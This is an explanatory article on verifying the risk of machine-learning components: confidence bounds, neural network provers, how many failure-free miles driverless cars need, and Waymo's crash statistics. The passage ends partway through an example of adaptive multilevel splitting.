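# Risk Verification for Machine-Learning Components

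## What it means to verify risk rather than prove safety

Risk verification means estimating or bounding the probability that a machine-learning component, or the system around it, does something unsafe. Engineers use it when nobody can prove that the unsafe behaviour never occurs. It draws on statistics, reliability engineering and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematical statements about programs. A typical result is a figure such as "at most one failure in a thousand uses", together with a measure of how well the evidence supports it.

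A pedestrian detector in a car, for example, takes in a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each marking a person. It is a learned component because its rule for finding people came from a training algorithm rather than a programmer. The algorithm adjusted millions of numerical parameters until the outputs fitted a large set of labelled images. A safety property is a requirement whose breach could lead to harm, such as the requirement that at least one box cover each pedestrian standing within 50 metres of the front of the car. The car is a safety-critical system, a term that the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses for any system whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment.

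### Three claims about one detector

A manufacturer could make three claims about this detector. Let x be an input, here a camera image, and let v(x) equal 1 if the detector violates the safety property on x and 0 otherwise. Let D be the input distribution, and let θ be the violation probability, the chance that v(x) = 1 for an input x drawn from D.

| Claim | In symbols | What it needs | What would refute it |
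|---|---|---|---|
| No input in the set S violates the property | v(x) = 0 for every x in S | A formal specification of S and of the property; an exact model of the component | One violating input in S |
| The violation probability under D is at most p | θ ≤ p | A distribution D; a way to recognise a violation | Evidence that violations make up more than p of D |
| The data support that bound with confidence 1−δ | P(θ ≤ B) ≥ 1−δ, where B is the bound computed from n samples | n independent samples from D, with a verdict on each | Dependent samples, samples from another distribution, or an error in the calculation |

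The first claim requires an exhaustive proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the claim in nearly the same symbols and contrasts proof with testing, which checks one input at a time and leaves the rest of the set untested. In practice, a program called a prover searches for a counterexample, an input in S that breaks the property. If the prover shows that none exists, the property holds.

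Such a proof concerns a mathematical model of the network, which can differ slightly from the network that runs in the car. Many provers assume exact arithmetic, while a real network computes with rounded numbers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between provers. Provers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 contest, the organisers counted one answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed program as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

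The second claim depends on D as much as on the detector. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the violation probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006. If 20% happen at night, it rises to about 0.0021, even though the detector is the same. A single missed pedestrian does not refute this claim, because a bound above zero allows some misses.

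The third claim is needed because nobody can observe θ directly. Engineers instead draw samples, count the violations and compute a bound. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write this kind of guarantee as P(err ≤ ε) > 1−δ, with ε in the place of p. One false bound does not refute the third claim, since the procedure may fail in a share δ of its uses. To check the procedure, engineers can run it many times on a simulated component whose violation probability is known and count how often the bound is too low.

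### Why p and δ are different numbers

Suppose a supplier reports that its detector is "99.9% safe with 95% confidence". Here p is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. The 99.9% is a claim that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand over a very long run of encounters drawn from D. The 95% describes the reliability of the test. If the supplier repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the repetitions would yield a true bound.

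A detector that meets the bound can still miss people. A fleet of cars with 100,000 pedestrian encounters a day could miss up to 100 people a day on average and stay within p. This is one reason not to read the sentence as "there is a 95% chance that the detector is safe".

The 95% is also not the probability that this particular bound is true. Suppose 100 suppliers each test a detector with δ = 0.05, and every detector has a violation probability of 0.002, twice the permitted value. On average, at most five detectors will pass, and none of those meets the bound, even though their suppliers correctly reported 95% confidence. To calculate the probability that a given detector meets the bound, a buyer would also need to know how common good detectors were before testing. Bayesian methods supply this as a prior distribution, which is an extra assumption that needs to be justified.

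In a test without any failures, the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than tightening the bound. Software for this kind of analysis has a separate setting for each. *NNV3* (2026) describes a verification program of the same name whose probabilistic mode lets the user choose a coverage, which corresponds to 1−p, and a confidence, which corresponds to 1−δ. Only the coverage describes the network. With both set to 0.999, the program needs 9,230 samples for each property.

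### What counts as an independent sample

The third claim assumes that each input is drawn independently from D, so the outcome of one draw carries no information about the next. Video can easily violate this assumption. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 600 images of a pedestrian in 20 seconds, all with the same coat, light and background. A detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in most of the others, so the 600 images provide far less evidence than 600 independent samples, and perhaps little more than one. An engineer who counts each image as a separate sample will be much too confident in the reported bound. The usual remedy is to treat each encounter as one sample, either by drawing a single frame from it or by scoring it as a whole.

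Reusing the test data causes a similar problem. If developers look at the failures, retrain the detector and test it on the same images again, the detector now depends on those images, and a good result on them shows little about new ones. Stopping a test as soon as the tally looks favourable has a comparable effect, unless the calculation accounts for the early stopping. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. This guards against reuse but does not guarantee that the team's data follow D. If the data follow a different distribution, the bound applies to that distribution instead, even when the sample is independent.

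### Why engineers accept a probability at all

Safety engineers have worked for decades with claims that leave room for failures. The National Academies call it a misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe, and define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can both be serious risks. Engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. That level depends on the setting, and engineers have to agree on it with companies, regulators and the public.

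Commercial aviation shows how low the level of risk can be. The report puts the 2022 fatality risk for jet aircraft at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Standards turn such expectations into requirements for individual parts. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which run from 1 for the least critical functions to 4 for the most critical. The National Academies give traffic lights at a junction as an example of level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of level 4.

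Reliability engineers express failure targets in two main units. One is probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen request for its function. It suits functions that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown. Bensalem and colleagues show that it has a direct counterpart in machine learning, the total probability of all the inputs on which the network gives a wrong answer. The two are equal if the input probabilities match the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. For the pedestrian detector, one demand is one encounter.

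The other unit is the failure rate per hour, which is the expected number of failures in an hour of operation. It suits functions that run continuously. Converting between the two units requires the number of demands per hour. If a detector fails on one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and the car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, the detector fails on average 0.02 times an hour, or once in 50 hours. If the car meets two an hour, the same detector fails on average once in 500 hours.

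The targets are far from what learned components achieve. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while current safety standards lead to failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical subsystems. They give no unit for the second figure, and mislabeling a photograph is not equivalent to a subsystem failing, so the factor of fifty million gives only a rough idea of the gap. Still, they consider the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". They conclude that designers must build the rest of the system to cope with a perception component that makes mistakes. To do that, designers need to know how often the component makes them.

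### Why perception networks resist proof

The first obstacle to proving the pedestrian detector safe is the specification. A proof requires a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody has a formula that separates pixel arrays that contain a pedestrian from those that do not, which is why engineers trained a network. The National Academies make the same point about identifying a car in an image, and add that for a learned component the training examples take the place of a written specification. Examples can never cover every combination of inputs, so the specification stays incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the component behaves sensibly between examples.

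Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one human-labelled photograph, for example of a pedestrian, let S be all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and check whether the network gives the same answer on all of S. This question is precise, but answering it does not establish how the network will classify the same pedestrian a second later, in another pose and a few hundred pixels to the left.

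Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition go further. For one, a team from Stony Brook University trained a generator, a second network that draws camera images of a vehicle at a stated distance, and joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The prover works on five numbers, the distance and four that control the surroundings, and checks whether the estimate agrees with the stated distance. This formally defines "a vehicle at this distance", but the definition depends on another learned component. The proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so someone still has to argue that real roads look like those images.

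The second obstacle is computation. The leading provers compute bounds layer by layer, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how this loses precision. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second layer adds them. The output is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A program that bounds each layer separately computes that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track their dependence on the same inputs, so it bounds the output between −4 and 4. It therefore can't confirm that the output is always below 3, although this is true.

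Better methods keep track of such dependencies. When their bounds are still too loose, the prover splits the problem into cases, for example by treating a neuron as switched on in one and off in the other, and computes new bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every split. For networks built from ReLU units, the common type of neuron that outputs zero for any negative value, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the prover has stored any bounds.

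Provers have nonetheless come a long way. The winning program of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That is not a success rate for real systems, because participants proposed the problems, voted on which ones to include, and often screened out those that were too easy. The content of the problems is more informative about the reach of the method:

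- The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. It works on images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one "for simplicity of verification".
- The two vision transformers, which use the architecture behind many current image models, have two and three layers and classify about 60% of their small test images correctly. The perturbation is one brightness step out of 255.
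- VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, also appears. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.
- In a set on indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

VGG16 is a reason to qualify the National Academies' statement that formal methods do not scale to large networks, because whether a network can be verified depends on the size of S as well as the number of parameters. For a car camera, however, a useful S would have to include every street scene in which a pedestrian might appear, and none of these problems has an S nearly that large.

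Some robustness problems remain undecided even for networks trained to make proofs easier. The organisers report on six such classifiers for small images, with 10,000 robustness problems each. The prover α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds per problem. The most accurate of the smaller-width networks for the CIFAR-10 image set classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the prover could certify only 66.0% as both correct and robust.

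A prover that finishes may also find a counterexample, as α,β-CROWN did for 1,182 of the 3,164 problems it settled. Some benchmarks contain counterexamples by design, so this share is not an estimate for networks in general. But Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real application seems unlikely. A counterexample disproves the claim that no input in S violates the property, and the engineer still has to decide whether the component is good enough to use. That decision depends on how probable the violations are.

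### What a proof offers that sampling cannot

A proof covers every input in its set, however improbable. Suppose the detector fails only on a pattern that appears once in ten billion images. A test with a million samples will almost certainly miss it, but a proof cannot succeed over a set that contains it. A proof also does not assume an input distribution. If the share of night driving quadruples after the car goes on sale, a proof over S remains valid for every input in S, while the bound on θ may fail. The same holds when an attacker picks the inputs instead of drawing them from D.

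Researchers disagree about how to rank the two kinds of guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues describe the statistical kind as weaker than a deterministic one, but recommend it because they consider the deterministic kind infeasible in practice. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, treat universal and statistical guarantees as different trade-offs and conclude that "Neither orders the other." Which view is right depends on which inputs the proof covers. If it covers every input that D can produce, then θ is zero and the proof is the stronger result. If it covers only part of them, violations can occur only outside the covered set S, so θ is at most the probability that an input falls outside S. For a component with a handful of numerical inputs, that probability may be very small. For a pedestrian detector whose proofs cover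 tiny neighbourhoods around a few thousand photographs, it is close to 1, so the bound gives the manufacturer almost no information about θ.

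## Road testing of driverless cars: what failure-free miles can show

The simplest way to bound a violation probability is to operate the system and count its failures. For a driverless car, engineers count crashes per mile. The method does not require knowing how the system works inside, so it suits a learned component as well as the whole car, but it takes a large amount of operation.

### From a count of failures to a bound

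Suppose a system fails on each independent trial with the same unknown probability θ. It completes n trials without a failure with probability (1−θ)ⁿ. If θ is greater than p, this probability is below (1−p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to claim θ ≤ p with confidence 1−δ therefore chooses n so that a system worse than p would pass at most a share δ of the time:

(1−p)ⁿ ≤ δ, and so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p)

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p trials. For p = 0.001, the exact formula gives 2,995 trials and the approximation gives 3,000. At 99% confidence, the exact formula gives 4,603 trials.

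Real tests often produce some failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, covers that case. If the system failed k times in n trials, the upper bound B is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n,i) Bⁱ (1−B)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

If a pedestrian detector misses 2 of 3,000 people, the 95% upper bound on its miss probability is 0.0021, three times the observed rate of 0.00067. At a miss probability of 0.0021, the detector would miss nobody with probability 0.0018, one person with probability 0.0115 and two with probability 0.0363, which add up to about 0.05. To claim a miss probability of at most 0.001 with the same confidence, the engineer would need about 4,700 trials with one miss or 6,300 with two. With p and δ both at 0.001, the same calculation reproduces NNV3's 9,230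 samples, the smallest test that supports the claim with one failure. A failure-free test would need 6,905.

Many published figures use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. With no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided 95% bound, and the difference matters when there is little data.

### How many miles match a human driver

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to cars. It treated each mile as one trial and used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

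Those miles would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Demonstrating an improvement takes far longer, as the other rows of their results make clear:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
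| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than this, if the cars are truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires 80% power, meaning that cars that are 20% better have an 80% chance of passing. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and these cars about 99. Chance alone would make the cars' count vary by about 10, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. With a 5% improvement, the gap shrinks and the requirement grows to 215 billion miles.

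Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and they recommended other evidence, including simulation. Their figures are also optimistic in one respect, because they treat the death rate for human drivers as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Why aircraft software is out of reach

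The target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. By the 3/p rule, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this target, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying without a break. The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

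In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one failure would take over a million years on average to appear when testing one computer, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

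Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. A curve fitted to this trend predicts that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Frequent faults appear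 first, so each later repair requires more testing and brings less improvement.

Engineers could also combine several programs. Suppose separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Three moderately reliable programs would appear to make one extremely reliable system, and testers could check each program in a feasible time.

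The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the failure probability for the hour could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Engineers can defend the assumption for physical hardware faults by giving each unit its own power supply and casing. But design errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams can make the same mistake.

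Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together, even when the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two versions never fail on 99% of inputs and each fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each then has an overall failure probability of 0.001, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But they fail together on one in a hundred of the hard inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs, which is a hundred times as often.

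The best-known experiment found the same pattern. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, then ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them, and the failures coincided so often that the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Such an experiment can refute independence for ordinary programs but cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence could report a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

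Both papers conclude, by different arguments, that engineers cannot collect enough evidence to confirm such a low failure rate before long use in service, even if they have achieved it. Littlewood and Strigini describe two responses. Aviation certifiers judge software by how its developers worked and set no numerical failure target for it. Britain's nuclear regulator advised designers to add separate protection and never to assume a failure probability on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure at 95% confidence.

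### Adding a prior belief

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test record, including how it was designed, how earlier versions performed and how it did in simulation. Bayesian inference turns such knowledge into a prior distribution and updates it with the observed operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, under a prior representing near-total ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. An engineer would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. A stronger prior shortens the test, but few engineers could defend a curve that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

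Conservative Bayesian inference is the main way to address this difficulty. Engineers state only the part of the prior they can defend, for example "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim.

For failure-free operation, that worst case has a simple form. Let q be the stated probability that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the larger rate that the engineer wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts all of q exactly at ε, where good systems are most likely to fail. It puts the remaining 1−q just above p, where bad systems are most likely to escape notice. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is then at least

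q(1−ε)ⁿ / [q(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−q)(1−p)ⁿ]

Take p as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε as a tenth of it and q as 90%. After 76 million miles, a car at rate ε would have had no deaths with probability 0.92, and a car at rate p with probability 0.44. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%. The prior has cut the requirement from 275 million miles to 76 million. How much it saves depends heavily on q:

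| Prior probability that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Death-free miles needed for 95% probability that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior probability of 50% that the car meets the target, the engineer needs more miles than the plain bound requires. A prior of 95% already implies the claim, so no driving is needed. Given the prior, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car meets the target, unlike the confidence level of the plain bound.

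The method works badly after a failure. If a death occurs, the least favourable prior puts all the good systems at a rate of exactly zero. Such a system could not have caused the death, so the guaranteed probability falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineer must also justify a lowest plausible rate. With that rate set at a hundredth of the human rate and q still at 90%, one death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to about 496 million, which is more than the 435 million that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires.

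The reduction in testing also does little for aircraft software. The same 90% belief in a failure rate ten times better than the target lowers the failure-free hours needed from 3 billion to about 830 million.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. A development process with a good record could help justify it. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts, with no prior knowledge, as (n+1)/(n+2), so eight successes would yield 90%. But each success would be an earlier product with a death rate below a tenth of the human rate, and establishing that would have required billions of miles per product. Evidence from crash reconstructions or simulation is easier to collect, but it requires its own assumptions.

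### The robotaxi record to June 2026

A decade after the RAND report, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has almost reached the report's best-known figure of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million in March, so the fleet now covers about 50 million miles in three months. The report's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need more than two years to drive that far.

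Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened.

The published rates imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A two-sided interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is exact, the reduction lies between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, about 183 against 1,024, the interval is narrower, about 79% to 85%. Waymo calculates its own intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method. Given the total number of crashes in both groups, the number involving Waymo follows a binomial distribution, and a bound on Waymo's share of the total converts into a bound on the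 ratio of the two rates.

The city figures show that a record with no failures can be weak evidence of safety. The counts in the table below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the last column applies the one-sided 95% bound to them.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes, Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
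|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 32 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, however, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record, and the upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is above the human rate. In Austin, the one-sided bound is below the human rate, but the upper limit of a two-sided interval, about 0.175, is slightly above it.

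The reductions also differ by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

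Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes, and many probably involve another driver running into the robotaxi. Collision Repair Mag reports that, in separate data to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

### Which human driver to compare with

The human benchmark is an estimate, and each choice made in calculating it shifts the result. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments matter because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

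Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious or airbag crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

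The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people, as well as old cars. Comparing against it therefore shows whether replacing the present mix of drivers reduces crashes, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this by separating out newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers overall and 90% lower than those for human drivers in recent models.

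Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Chance variation in the count alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%, and the researchers' judgments add uncertainty that is harder to quantify.

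The institute found a smaller advantage than Waymo did, partly because it included crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, it found an 81% reduction. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

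All these figures describe the whole vehicle in its present surroundings. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off. A crash rate is therefore not the error rate of the driving software. It also does not carry over to places where the cars have not driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the fleet uses only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's cities have little or no snow.

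### Whether fatal crashes can be judged

The miles driven so far cannot show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. A rough calculation supports this. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the fleet is safer.

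The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It includes motorcycles, lorries, freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. A proper comparison would use the rate of fatal crashes on the same city streets.

An answer may still come much sooner than the RAND report's 11 billion miles suggest, because that figure assumes an improvement of only 20%. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the national rate, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of confirming that it was lower. At its pace in spring 2026, the fleet would reach that distance in about a year and a half.

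### What a software update does to the evidence

The binomial calculation assumes that θ stays constant throughout the test, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less statistical power, and notes that recent miles carry more weight as the fleet grows. The pooled figure is a fair estimate of the service's record so far, but weaker evidence about a newly released version.

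An update can remove one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. The only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without failure. They add that in some large systems, repairs eventually did as much harm as good on average. Retraining a neural network makes the problem harder, because it can change millions of parameters at once, including those behind behaviour nobody meant to alter.

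If engineers counted only the miles since the last update, they would lose most of the evidence. Suppose a version stays in use for a month and covers 17 million miles. If it has no serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.18 per million miles, slightly below the human benchmark of 0.21. If it has no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is about 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the national rate.

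Engineers can count miles driven before an update as evidence for the new version only if they have reason to believe that the update did not make the car less safe. Suppose a Bayesian analysis gives a 95% probability that the old version met its target, and the engineers are 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that the new version meets the target is then at least 94%. After ten such updates, this guaranteed minimum falls to 85% unless new driving evidence raises it.

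For this reason Waymo does not use its crash statistics to approve a release. It tests each candidate against separate acceptance criteria and writes a safety case, a structured document that explains why the developer considers the system safe enough to deploy. Waymo later uses the road record to check whether that approval process works.

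## A collision-detection network: proof and violation probability compared

A small neural network running on its own can process billions of inputs in a few minutes, whereas a road test yields one trial per mile, so engineers can look for much rarer failures in a component than in a whole car. They usually cannot check their estimate of the component's violation probability, because nobody knows the true value. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) by choosing a network small enough for provers to prove or disprove every property they tested.

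The network takes six numbers that describe the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. It has a layer of 40 linear units, a pooling layer that passes on the largest value in each group, a layer of 19 ReLU units and two outputs. Rüdiger Ehlers introduced it in 2017 as a benchmark with 500 properties. Each property requires the output to meet a condition for every input in a given region. Exhaustive proof shows that 328 of the properties hold. The other 172 each have at least one violating input.

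A prover returns the same answer whether a property fails on half of its region or on a ten-billionth of it. Webb and colleagues wanted to distinguish such cases and to see whether their estimates would agree with the proofs about which properties hold.

### The violation probability as an integral

For each property, they define a score s(x) that is zero or more when input x violates the property and negative otherwise. If the network should answer "collision", for example, s(x) can be its output for "no collision" minus its output for "collision". The closer the score is to zero from below, the closer the network is to a wrong answer. As before, v(x) equals 1 for a violation, here when s(x) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. If D(x) is the density of the input distribution, the violation probability is

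θ = ∫ v(x) D(x) dx

Webb and colleagues used a uniform distribution over each property's region, which makes θ the share of the region's volume that violates the property. Real traffic is not uniform, so θ is not a crash rate, and a realistic distribution would have to come from driving data.

Nobody can solve this integral directly for a network of useful size. Plain Monte Carlo estimates it by drawing n inputs and counting violations, with a relative standard error of about 1/√(nθ). An error of 10% requires 100 million samples if θ is 10⁻⁶, and a trillion if θ is 10⁻¹⁰.

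### How multilevel splitting works

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Kahn and Harris published the basic idea in 1951, to estimate how many particles pass through a material. The method sets a series of rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … that ends at zero, and uses the fact that an input must pass all the lower thresholds to reach the last one:

θ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the threshold before it)

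Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. The program chooses the thresholds as it runs:

1. It draws 10,000 inputs from D and computes the score of each.
2. It sets the threshold at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach. If that score is above zero, it sets the threshold at zero instead.
3. It multiplies its running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs at or above the threshold.
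4. It discards the inputs below the threshold and draws 10,000 copies at random from the survivors, so that each survivor appears about ten times.
5. It moves each copy by a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current position. The program proposes a small change to the input and accepts it if the new input is still in the region and at or above the threshold. Otherwise, the copy stays where it is. After 1,000 proposals, the copies have spread out and behave roughly like fresh draws from the part of D above the threshold.
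6. It returns to step 2 with the new inputs and stops once the threshold has reached zero.

The acceptance rule in step 5 is the Metropolis–Hastings rule for a uniform distribution. For another distribution, the program would also compare the densities of the old and new inputs, and would sometimes reject a move to a less probable one. The program adjusts the size of its moves so that it accepts about 23% of them. Tiny moves would leave the copies bunched together, and it would reject nearly all large ones.

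Suppose a property has a violation probability of one in a million. A run might look like this, with made-up thresholds:

| Round | Threshold | Share of inputs that reach it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.2 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −3.7 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
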